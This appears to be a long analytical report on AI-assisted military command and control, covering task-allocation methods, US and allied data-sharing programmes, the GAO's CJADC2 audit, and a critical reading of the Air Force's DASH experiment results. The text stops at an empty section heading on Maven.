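Suppose two contacts need a closer look, and a ship and a patrol aircraft are available. The ship can reach contact A in 20 minutes and contact B in 30. The aircraft can reach A in 10 minutes and B in 25. If the crews plan separately, both head for A because it is closer, and nobody goes to B. They can make this mistake even when their displays are identical and accurate, so a shared picture isn't enough to coordinate them.

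If one planner assigns a unit to each contact, there are two possible plans:

| Plan | Aircraft's travel time | Ship's travel time | Total travel time | Time until both contacts have a visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to A, ship to B | 10 min | 30 min | 40 min | 30 min |
| Aircraft to B, ship to A | 25 min | 20 min | 45 min | 25 min |

The first plan has the least total travel time, and the second finishes earliest. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) calls these two quantities total effort and makespan, and both are common objectives in research on teams of robots. The better objective depends on the situation. A commander who must identify both contacts before a convoy arrives in 25 minutes needs the second plan, while one who is short of flying hours, or more worried about A, will prefer the first. More computing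 power can't settle this, because the plans serve different objectives. Choosing the objective is therefore a command judgement, even if a programmer made the choice years earlier.

Each objective can also have side effects. *Sampling-Based Multi-Modal Multi-Robot Multi-Goal Path Planning* (2025) warns that minimising the finish time alone can produce unnecessary movement. In the second plan, for example, the ship could wander about for five minutes on its way to A without delaying the finish, so a program that counts only the finish time has no reason to prevent it. The paper's answer is to blend the two objectives with a weight, w. One simple version is:

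cost = (1 − w) × finish time + w × total travel time

The first plan then scores 30 + 10w and the second 25 + 20w. The program picks the lower score, so it chooses the second plan when w is below 0.5 and the first when w is above 0.5. An obscure setting in a configuration file can therefore determine where the aircraft goes. Giving the contacts different priorities can also change the plan. If the program minimizes the sum of the arrival times, each weighted by the contact's importance, it sends the aircraft to B only when B is more than twice as important as A.

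With two units and two contacts, anyone can compare the plans by hand, but as with matching reports to tracks, the number of combinations grows very fast. A central computer also needs up-to-date information from every unit, which poor radio links may prevent. Many robot teams therefore use a form of auction, in which each vehicle bids for tasks and the team agrees on the winners by exchanging messages. This is easier to run over weak links, but it can give worse plans. Suppose the ship were 12 minutes from A and 40 from B. An auction that accepts the lowest bid first would give A to the aircraft, which bids 10, and send the ship to B, for a total of 50 minutes. Sending the ship to A and the aircraft to B would take only 37. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites an analysis that found this weakness in a popular family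 of auction methods, whose scoring rules do not inherently minimize total travel. It also describes a version in which vehicles broadcast only when something happens, which reduced communication by 52% with equally good assignments.

### Keeping friendly units apart

When several units are moving, planners have to keep them from colliding or getting in one another's way, which is called deconfliction. In the basic check, two planned routes conflict if they come too close in position, altitude and time all at once. If a ship's helicopter is due to climb through the path of a returning drone, the planner can delay the launch by two minutes or bring the drone in higher. A program can check every pair of routes with fixed rules, and a person can use a map to verify any conflict it reports.

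Learning becomes more useful when units choose their own paths as they go. In the drone mission that Lingel and colleagues imagined, software would schedule launches and recoveries and clear airspace for the drones' routes in and out and for the area they are to watch. The drones would work out their exact paths inside that area among themselves, so a planner could keep other aircraft out of the whole area but could not check the individual paths in advance.

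Vessels face a similar problem but must also follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. *Control of Marine Robots in the Era of Data-Driven Intelligence* (2025) reviews research in which groups of uncrewed boats learn by trial and error to avoid one another. One method estimates collision risk and is designed to reduce rule violations. A fixed program could still run alongside such a method to calculate how close the boats will come and overrule any manoeuvre that would bring them closer than a set limit.

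### Drafting courses of action

A course of action combines these decisions into one plan. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide military planning into analysing the mission, developing options, testing them through wargames or simulation, and choosing one. Software can help with the first three steps while the commander makes the choice. They propose a design for the whole process but report no test results. They add that few evaluations of complete systems are public, partly because of military secrecy.

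NATO's study of AI in air planning is one of the few with a published account. *Navigating the Realm of Artificial Intelligence in AirC2* (Meeuwissen, 2025) describes the project, which began in late 2017 under German leadership. Researchers watched planners in a large exercise in 2019 and found that composite air operations, in which many aircraft fly one coordinated mission, took the most effort. They then built a software agent that learned from thousands of practice scenarios. At the exercise Kalkar Sky in February 2022, the agent received the same data as the human planners and produced several limited plans, each in no more than 30 seconds. The commander could choose between the human and machine plans, and staff could use a machine plan as a first draft and add timings and other detail.

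The test was small, and the problem was much simpler than the real one. The agent didn't have to deal with bad weather, night flying or targets whose locations were unknown, and the exercise didn't test air-to-air refuelling or defensive fighter patrols in detail. Meeuwissen also notes that planners need some of the 72-hour cycle to prepare aircraft and supplies several days ahead, and faster software can't shorten that part.

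### Optimisation, reinforcement learning and language models

Planning software mostly uses three families of method, and they differ in how much a person can check.

| Method | Input | Output | What it learns | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Units, tasks, travel times, limits and an objective | An assignment, route or schedule | Nothing | Every input, limit and objective, and sometimes a proof that no better plan exists |
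| Reinforcement learning | A simulator and a reward during training, then the current situation | A next move or a complete plan | A policy, which is a rule for choosing moves | Whether the plan obeys the limits and how well it scores, but rarely why the policy chose it |
| Language model | An order in plain language, with a description of the units, rules and situation | A draft plan, a summary, or instructions for another program | Patterns in text, usually before anyone applies it to planning | Each written step, against the order and the rules |

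#### Optimisation

An optimisation program searches for the plan that scores best on an explicit formula. In the two-contact example, let tᵢⱼ be the time unit i needs to reach contact j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit goes there and 0 if it doesn't. To find the least total travel time, the program minimises Σ tᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, on condition that each unit gets one contact and each contact gets one unit. To find the earliest finish, it minimises a number T, on condition that no tᵢⱼxᵢⱼ exceeds T. An officer can see which line sets the objective and can change the objective by editing that line.

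*Marine Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Scheduling to Maximise Scientific Impact* (2026) uses this kind of model to help operators schedule a whole fleet of uncrewed marine vehicles before a mission starts. The paper leaves rapid replanning, for instance when a task fails or a battery runs down faster than expected, for future work. The difficulty is usually speed, because the program has to solve each new problem from scratch.

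#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software practises in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. Most of the computing is done during this training, before the software is used. In *Critic-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Coverage Path Planning*, Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026) trained software to plan search routes for a single vehicle. They divided irregular sea areas into hexagonal cells, and the vehicle had to pass through each cell exactly once. During training, the software tried several routes through the same area, scored them by length and number of turns, and made the choices in the better routes more likely.

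Training took about 440 hours on a graphics processor. The policy could then plan a route through a new area in about 32 milliseconds, while an exact optimisation program took 229 seconds on average to find routes that were only about 0.6% shorter. The policy failed in 9 of 1,000 test areas, each time because it used up the cells of a narrow passage before finishing both sides. It depended on fixed rules. One blocked illegal moves, and another ended a practice run as soon as some cells became unreachable. In a shorter training experiment, removing the second rule cut the success rate from 98.1% to 24.8%. The study used artificial areas and one vehicle, so it supports the case for fast replanning but not yet for coordinating a mixed force.

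A person or a simple program can check that such a route covers every cell, but it is harder to check that the reward matches what the commander wants today. A policy that learned to minimise total travel time would keep sending the aircraft to A even after the commander's priority changed to the earliest finish, unless its designers had trained it to take the objective as an input.

Results from games, where reinforcement learning had its most famous successes, may not carry over to military command. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study, compared the two. Most games have fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, and a program can play them millions of times. Commanders' guidance changes, some of their goals are vague, and there may be only dozens of past cases to learn from for a task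 like rescuing isolated personnel. The study also rated ten AI systems from 0 to 4 on several qualities. The four systems that learn averaged 0 on assuredness, meaning whether an expert can establish that a system works as intended, while the other six averaged 3.3. The learning systems also scored worse on how little data they need, by 0.8 to 3.7, but did better on computational efficiency, by 3.3 to 1.8. These ratings were expert judgements about a small sample and predate today's language models, but the study's recommendation to combine methods has held up well in later designs.

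#### Language models

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude that of these models' abilities, summarising and drafting have the most direct military uses. An officer might ask for a summary of the night's reports on a contact, and can check it against the reports. Drafting whole plans is more ambitious. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier system, COA-GPT, which takes mission information as text or images and returns draft courses of action within seconds.

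Ud Din, Akram and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection*, show how to make a draft plan easier to check. Their system plans port inspections by an uncrewed boat and a drone that takes off from its deck. The language model receives the task in plain English, along with a description of the port, the safety rules and a list of permitted actions. In one example it returns seven steps: the boat sails to a position near a crane, the drone takes off, flies to the crane, inspects it, returns and lands, and the boat goes home. Each step lists the earlier steps that must come first, and a separate program holds it back until they are complete. A supervisor can read the plan line by line. However, the language model also writes these preconditions. If it omitted the requirement that the drone land before the boat leaves, a program that only compares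 the list with the completed steps would not detect the error.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning spacecraft manoeuvres, gives the language model a smaller role. The model turns an operator's command into a formal specification, later stages fill in missing details, and an optimisation program calculates a path that stays within the safety limits. The same design could suit ships and aircraft, because the plan's calculations would not depend on a language model's arithmetic.

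The result would still depend on how the language model interprets the order. Strachan's *Team Players* discusses a US prize challenge for software that directs several uncrewed vehicles from plain-language commands. It warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions and that small differences in wording can change the meaning. In the two-contact example, a commander might naturally order "Identify both contacts as soon as possible", which fits either plan. If the language model takes this to mean the least total travel time, the optimisation program will correctly prove that the aircraft should go to A, and B will wait 30 minutes instead of 25. The commander can catch this only if the display shows the objective along with the plan, and it should preferably show the other plan too.

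## How far have armed forces joined their air and naval systems?

Planning software can only use the data that reach it. Link 16 and CEC already carry tracks and radar measurements between ships and aircraft. Newer programmes try to share the other information a staff needs, such as intelligence, supplies and other services' plans, and they are at very different stages.

| Effort | Run by | State in 2026 |
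|---|---|---|
| Link 16 and CEC | US and allied forces; US Navy | In service for many years |
| CJADC2's shared command software | US Department of Defense | In use at some headquarters, with a large expansion planned |
| Project Overmatch | US Navy | In service on part of the fleet, with frequent new software |
| Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) | US Air Force | Mostly in development, with related equipment on trial in exercises |
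| Joint Fires Network | Air Force-led office with a Navy deputy | A working prototype on its way to becoming a permanent programme |
| Integrated Combat System | US Navy | First software delivery made; one system for the whole surface fleet is still a plan |
| Nordic Warden | Ten northern European countries, led by the UK | In service for watching merchant ships |
| Multi-Domain Precision Warfare | China | A concept, with little public evidence of what works |

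### The minimum capability and the audit

In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defense secretary, announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". The phrase adapts a software term for the smallest usable version of a product. *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (Clark, 2024) reports that teams of operators and engineers built it in six months from software applications, integrated data and concepts for using them. Breaking Defense adds that the parts came from several projects, some run by the services and some by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), and that it had been tried in an all-service experiment in December 2023. Hicks called it fast and reliable but, citing security, did not say where or for what task it was meant to be used. Outsiders therefore couldn't check her claim or tell how many ships and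 aircraft the capability covered.

GAO's April 2025 audit is the best independent check. Its staff read classified documents and met officials from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. They found some successes. CDAO had held 12 experiments, about one every three months, using live data on operational networks. One joined two large data systems so that planners could see at once whether supplies would support a proposed course of action. Staff had previously collected the two sets of information separately and combined them in documents and slides. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that tools from another experiment had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. This is the command's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the targets were the right ones.

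Hicks's claim is compatible with the audit, because a minimum capability can work in a few places while the wider effort lacks direction. GAO found four main problems with that effort.

The first problem was that the services and commands were building their own systems largely separately. GAO lists data-sharing projects at eight combatant commands, as well as separate efforts by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Missile Defense Agency. Each organisation had sensible reasons to meet its own needs, but GAO expected this approach to deliver CJADC2 much more slowly, "if at all".

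Second, the department had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. A cross-functional team drawn from the services, commands and central staff had been coordinating CJADC2 since 2020 and had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, technical designs and campaign plans. Its clearest document, from October 2024, lists 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking targets continuously, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies. Even so, officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and Air Force officials said the documents hadn't changed how they thought about command and control. In its briefings, the team describes CJADC2 as having no single defined end-state, so it is hard to tell how much of it is finished.

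The third problem was overly restrictive classification. Command data often reveals where forces are, so much of it is highly classified, and data at each level may be confined to certain networks. A further label, NOFORN, bars all foreigners from access. It applies to one database that officials considered critical to cooperation with Australia and the United Kingdom. Such labels are hard to change later, even when everyone agrees they are too strict. Each service can classify its data, but that power does not let it arrange transfers between classification levels.

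Finally, no one had taken responsibility for several of the hardest problems. The department's 2022 strategy made the cross-functional team responsible for addressing challenges, but CJADC2's leaders told GAO that these were outside their remit. Officials knew of no other body working on classification or several of the other problems.

GAO recommended that the department establish a framework to guide investment and track progress, set up a way to share lessons from experiments and operations, and identify and address the main obstacles. The second recommendation responds to a complaint from an Army corps that had run its own successful series of experiments. The corps told auditors that other units would struggle to copy its results because nobody had written formal guidelines. The department agreed with the second and third recommendations and partly with the first, arguing that its existing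 process for managing groups of programmes could serve this purpose. GAO replied that the process was not yet fully in place for CJADC2. In late July 2026 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed enough action to close them, though the department may have done some of the work.

Clark and Patt, in an article for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, view the piecemeal approach more favourably. They argue that universal standards imposed from above could take decades to produce a connected force, and that CJADC2 improved once its new team began connecting the particular systems needed for current operational problems. The experiments support their point about speed. But GAO's first recommendation is for guidance and a measure of progress, neither of which requires forcing every system into one standard. Without them, a fleet in the Pacific may never receive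 a connection that has worked in the Middle East.

### One platform for everyone

The department now wants to replace some of this patchwork with common software. It has requested more than $2 billion for command applications in fiscal year 2027, against planned spending of over $240 million in 2026 and $103 million in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026). Officials came close to conceding GAO's case when they wrote in the budget papers that the money would move the capability on from "fragmented deployments" and pay for rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability.

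More than $1.5 billion of the request would widen access to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from many sources for planning and operations. Giving every headquarters the same product would reduce the isolation that GAO found, but it would also mean relying heavily on one company. Officials from several organisations had already told GAO that they feared being locked in to a contractor whose AI software CDAO used in its experiments. GAO doesn't name the contractor.

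The department is also adding AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. It launched a project called Agent Network in June 2026 with three combatant commands. MeriTalk reports that the agents are meant to support planning, "predictive targeting" and decisions under human supervision.

### The Navy's programmes

The US Navy started Project Overmatch in October 2020 to help commanders decide faster and keep ships communicating under attack. It has published few details, citing competition with Russia and China. At least three carrier strike groups had the technology by March 2024, according to C4ISRNet (2024). By January 2026, more than 80 ships were deploying with it, according to *Anticipating the Future Fight*, a Navy article (Chen, 2026).

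The number of ships with the equipment does not measure how well crews use it. In 2025 the project's staff trained 590 sailors on five systems. Commander Rebecca Adams, who leads the installation work, told Chen that bypassing the usual four-to-six-year acquisition cycle creates risks, including "the lack of robust training". Adams thinks the Navy should accept more risk than usual so that sailors are familiar with the tools before a war. Her argument is reasonable for a communications tool that fails visibly, but weaker for software that ranks threats, because a poorly trained crew may not notice when the ranking is wrong.

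The Integrated Combat System is more ambitious. Ships of different classes have different combat systems, the software and equipment that connect their sensors, displays and weapons. NAVSEA (2022), the Navy command that buys ships and their weapons, set the goal of one common system across the surface fleet. In *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023), Rear Admiral Fred Pyle describes how a group of ships could then "operate as a single system". Their combat systems would jointly determine a best course of action using the ships' positions, remaining munitions and other factors, and decision aids would help people act on it quickly. Pyle called this a concept at the time.

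In May 2026 Lockheed Martin delivered the first software version built for this system to the Navy (Lockheed Martin, 2026). It combines the existing Aegis software with new infrastructure, including a redesigned display component and a way to package programs that makes them easier to update. The company plans updates every six months. Separating software from a ship's particular hardware is a necessary step, but the announcement does not list joint planning by several ships among the new features, so a common plan for aircraft carriers, amphibious ships and Aegis destroyers remains a goal.

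### The Air Force's programmes

ABMS is the central project of an Air Force office that opened in 2022 to bring roughly 50 programmes into one "battle network". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says* reports that the office grew from about 200 staff and $250 million to thousands of employees and a budget of several billion dollars. The Air Force has requested another $1.04 billion for ABMS in fiscal year 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Beyond Aircraft & Missiles*. Because the request is for research, development and testing, much of the system is evidently unfinished. A light, deployable operations-centre kit for the wider network supported a large Pacific exercise in 2025, according to AFLCMC, an Air Force acquisition centre.

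The Joint Fires Network joins air and naval forces more directly by combining targeting data from several services into a common picture that planners use to assign attacks. It began as a prototype for Indo-Pacific Command, and an Air Force-led office took it over in October 2025. Blumenstein (2026), in *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network*, quotes its leader as saying that the prototype needs management and support around it so that it can grow. A network across the Pacific needs spare parts, training and round-the-clock technical support, because it cannot rely only on the engineers who built the prototype.

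Networks also depend on aircraft to carry sensors and crews. The Pentagon left the planned E-7 radar aircraft out of its 2027 budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Zeroes Out E-7 in Budget, Leaving Its Future Uncertain*. An analyst cited in the article argues that the layer of command such aircraft provide between ground bases and satellites is too important to neglect.

### Allies and China

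The newer programmes also include allies. In early 2025 the US Navy signed an Overmatch agreement with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agreement lets those countries place staff in the project team, according to ExecutiveBiz's *5 Key Navy Project Overmatch Updates*. That spring, more than 6,000 people from these five countries and France took part in Project Convergence, a US Army-led series of trials. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an article in the US military publication The Watch, presents 2025 as the year CJADC2 moved from experiments to developing operational capability. This claim is more modest than Hicks's because it describes only the start of development.

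The United States can't complete an allied data-sharing network alone, because its partners also need agreements with each other. GAO gives the example of Australia and Japan, which could not join the same network if each had agreed to share data with the United States but not with the other. The number of two-way agreements needed grows quickly as countries join. Six countries would need 15, and the United States would be a party to only five. Agreements that cover several countries avoid this problem, but every member has to accept the same terms.

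Outside the United States, Nordic Warden shows that ten countries can run a shared warning system. But this is easier than running a combat network, because merchant ships openly broadcast much of the data and the system doesn't guide weapons. NATO's air-planning agent, described earlier, got as far as one exercise.

China is pursuing a counterpart called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, describes as China's version of the US effort or a countermeasure to it. The concept alone does not show how many Chinese ships and aircraft can exchange data. There is no Chinese equivalent of GAO's audit to compare with official claims, so public evidence cannot show which country is ahead.

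### Obstacles at sea and in the air

A headquarters on land can use software that runs in distant data centres, but a ship may lose its satellite link to jamming, damage or bad weather, or switch off its transmitters to avoid detection. It can then use only the data and computers aboard. The 2027 budget request includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for front-line users with poor connections, to supplement cloud software such as Maven.

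Even a working link may be too slow to send raw sensor data. A hypothetical ship that recorded one terabyte a day would need more than nine days to send each day's data at 10 megabits a second. Tracks are much smaller, so ships can share those and keep the raw recordings. But developers of machine-learning models want the recordings because they show what sensors detect in real conditions. Stuart Wagner, the Navy Department's chief data and AI officer, warned that systems often overwrite or delete sensor data before the data reach a place where anyone can use them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy, Marines Set to Release Joint AI and Data Strategy*.

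Security rules add delay. Wagner said that new software can wait months for approval, while measures and countermeasures on the battlefield now change in under 24 hours. One remedy Wagner proposed is to automate classification, because people reading policy manuals can't keep up with a live data feed. But an automated classifier that is too strict would still keep data from allies, and one that is too lenient could reveal a submarine's position to everyone on the network.

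Incompatible formats are a more ordinary obstacle. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in The Watch says most US defence systems communicate in about a dozen different software languages. GAO also found that some contractors' interfaces are proprietary, which can restrict the government's ability to connect or update applications. A gateway can translate between formats, but some meanings are lost. If one system labels contacts friendly, neutral, suspect or hostile, and another has no "suspect" label, the gateway's designer has to translate "suspect" as either "hostile" or "unknown", and either choice changes what the receiving crew sees.

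Ships of the same class can also run different versions of Aegis. The Navy plans six successive releases within one generation of the software, and ships with the newest radars need a different generation, Baseline 10. In exercises in March 2025, the cruiser USS Chosin and the destroyer USS Mustin tracked targets together over CEC. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports performance issues in both Aegis and CEC during the exercises but does not attribute them to a difference in versions. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin cut the test period short. DOT&E also judged one recent release unsuitable for operations because of low reliability and availability.

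Testing is much slower than the planned updates. The first destroyer with Baseline 10 reached the Navy in June 2023, and testers expect to finish evaluating that version in fiscal year 2028. A six-month cycle would produce about ten updates in that time. Small updates need less testing than a new generation, and Lockheed Martin's schedule includes certification. But ships in a carrier group may install updates at different times, so testers would need to check the combinations of versions that the group takes to sea, in addition to certifying each ship's software.

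## Does AI help commanders decide faster and better?

AI tools clearly help staffs produce plans faster. It is much less certain that they help commanders make better decisions, partly because most published figures measure speed (the time it takes to produce a plan or reach a decision) and volume (the number of plans or targets a staff gets through in a given period). Fewer measure accuracy (the share of plans that are sound, with enough fuel, a suitable weapon and a correctly identified target) or outcome (what happens afterwards, such as whether a ship survives). A staff could gain speed and volume while losing accuracy, for instance by proposing ten times as many targets and checking each one less carefully.

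### The first two DASH experiments

The most systematic public evidence comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since April 2025. The team responsible for ABMS leads the series with a battle laboratory and Air Force human performance researchers. In each two-week round, companies write software for a small part of command, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar consoles, then try it in simulated combat. The parts come from an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

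DASH 1 tested software that helps battle managers decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable towards something on their display, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and a military coding team wrote the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing equipment, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software itself responded to more than twice as many problems as the unaided humans and generated three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said the software's errors were on par with the humans' errors.

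The sevenfold figure is useful because it comes from timing people working with the software, as they would in a real command post. But everyone did the unaided run first, so part of the gain may come from practice. A stronger design would give half the crews the software in their first run and swap the scenarios between the two conditions. The account also omits the number of participants, so readers can't tell whether a few fast crews produced most of the improvement.

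DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best weapon or other capability for a target. Six companies and a military team took part. In the 45-minute simulated battles that a DefenseScoop reporter watched, the software gave battle managers a ranked list of options for each new tasking. The options included aircraft, Navy destroyers, Army missile-defence batteries, satellites and cyber operations. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a crewed reconnaissance aircraft when something needs investigating, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A tool that suggests options from outside a person's own service could therefore be valuable even if it saved no time.

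The speed figures for DASH 2 are hard to compare. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports recommendations in under 10 seconds and 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the ABMS team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, another member of the team, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced 10 in roughly eight seconds, which means it finished its set of plans 120 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the time per plan instead and reports a 400-fold difference.

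The 120-fold and 400-fold figures leave out the time a person needs to check the plans. If an officer spent one minute on each of the 10 plans, the whole process would take just over 10 minutes, which is less than a twofold gain over the original 16 minutes.

Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can consider 300 plans for one target, so the benefit depends on how well the software ranks them. Ohlund said the software could rank them by the commander's intent and the changing situation, but the Air Force has not released figures on how often the top-ranked plan was the best.

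The official release described the DASH 2 tools' accuracy as on par with human performance, while Claude told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true, because people make mistakes too. But at the same error rate, the tools will produce more faulty plans because they write so many more. If one plan in 10 is faulty, a crew that writes three plans will most likely have no faulty ones, while a program that writes 300 will have about 30.

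Some of the errors were also hard to spot. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather, a plan that looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't checked the forecast. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. According to the official release, one change to an algorithm would have raised a company's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is a projection, not a test result, but it suggests that many of the errors had a single cause. Software repeats such a fault in every plan it affects until someone finds and fixes it.

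### DASH 3 and its headline figures

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the task was to generate whole courses of action. Seven teams again supplied software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

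Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute to produce plans that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

These figures compare the best machine with typical people. Picking the best of several scores favours the machine even if all the tools are equally good. Suppose seven tools each produce viable plans 80% of the time, and judges score 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 90% through luck alone. Such luck couldn't explain a gap as wide as 97% to 48%, but it could inflate the winner's score. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The Air Force has published only the winner's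 score and the overall human score.

The organisers also deliberately made the problems hard for the human participants. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that they wanted to take operators outside their normal training, and gave them an hour to solve problems involving several services. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including the performance of missiles and jammers, and people often forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained.

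The winning company also had an advantage because its developers had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form their software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed, which would add to the time needed to produce a plan. The 48% figure shows how battle managers coped with unfamiliar problems and equipment, but it is weak evidence of how they perform in their usual jobs. Still, CJADC2 is supposed to help with unfamiliar joint problems, and a battle manager who knows little about destroyers may need such a tool more than an expert does.

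The published accounts also give no detailed criteria for how the Air Force judged whether a plan was viable, and they don't indicate whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Blind scoring matters because a neatly formatted machine plan could look more convincing than a hurried human one, and because the organisation running the test is also developing the technology.

The simulation couldn't fully represent bad weather, so staff announced events such as airfield closures manually. This is a significant gap because a test with little weather in it can't show that the developers have fixed the infrared problem from DASH 2. Ohlund did say that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in DASH 3.

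Even a perfect viability score would not show that the plans were good. For the disabled ship, one plan might send the nearest destroyer to stand guard, while another keeps the destroyer with its carrier and protects the ship with fighters and a tanker aircraft. Both could have enough fuel and suitable weapons. The better choice depends on how likely an attack on the carrier is and how much risk the admiral will accept. Testers could measure quality by having experienced officers rank the plans blind, or by playing each plan many times against a capable opponent and counting the losses, but the published DASH 3 results include neither measure.

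Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If all the steps took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the process by only about 8%. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who was sceptical at first, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Staffs would probably use such tools in much the same way at first.

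### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tools in an experiment called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. One tool proposed actions, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third added the supporting units required for each match. The tools came from different companies, and a government program passed data between them. Space Force personnel worked alongside the battle managers.

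In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could finish five or six in that time with the software. This is one crew's estimate, and the gain includes a week's practice, but it counts tasks people completed, not just options a machine generated. The number and quality of the plans rose sharply in the second week as developers acted on the operators' feedback. The operators were also the expert evaluators, so they were judging tools they had helped to shape.

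Errors compound when tools are linked. If each of the three tools gave a sound answer 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. A person or a later tool would have to catch the errors in the other 27%. The early results don't show how often this happened. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way and described only a trend towards faster decisions and more options.

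Another DASH round followed in July 2026. The battle laboratory's veteran operators wrote the scenarios, and the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, changed during the simulation. Software measured the crews' performance with and without the new tools and displayed the results as the trials ran. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or viability figures from those measurements.

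Ohlund says later experiments will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems would be closer to real command but harder to score, because a judge can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether to risk the aircraft.

### A language model without an internet connection

The DASH tools ran in an office building with good connections. Ships and intelligence units without an outside connection need software that runs on local computers. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for the Brazilian Air Force and tested it in a small pilot study.

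The system answers questions about military manuals. It searches the manuals for relevant passages, ranks them, and gives up to five to a language model, which writes an answer. Analysts can trace the answer to its source. The researchers ran the system on one workstation with a laptop graphics processor. They tested it with ten multiple-choice questions on electromagnetic waves and antennas, which analysts must understand to identify radars and other electronic equipment in reconnaissance images. Four trained image analysts answered the same questions and could consult the manual.

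| Participant | Correct answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 of 10 | 26 min |
| Analyst 2 | 10 of 10 | 42 min |
| Analyst 3 | 10 of 10 | 23 min |
| Analyst 4 | 8 of 10 | 15 min |
| System, answers only | 8 of 10 | 7.1 min |
| System, with written reasons | 8 of 10 | 20.3 min |

According to the abstract, the system "matches the human score (8/10)", but only the lowest-scoring analyst got 8, and the human average was 9.5. The speed advantage also depends on whether the system has to give reasons, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for checking its work. It took 7.1 minutes to give answers alone and nearly three times as long to give reasons as well. A smaller model gave answers alone in half a minute and got seven right, but it got only five right when it also had to give reasons.

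A test with four people and ten questions is too small to show which is more accurate, and the models were small, so newer ones may well do better. More importantly, no analyst used the system during the test. The analysts wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7, so there is a need for help. The researchers plan to repeat that task with the system, which would test whether it makes analysts faster without making them less accurate.

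### Maven and the war with Iran

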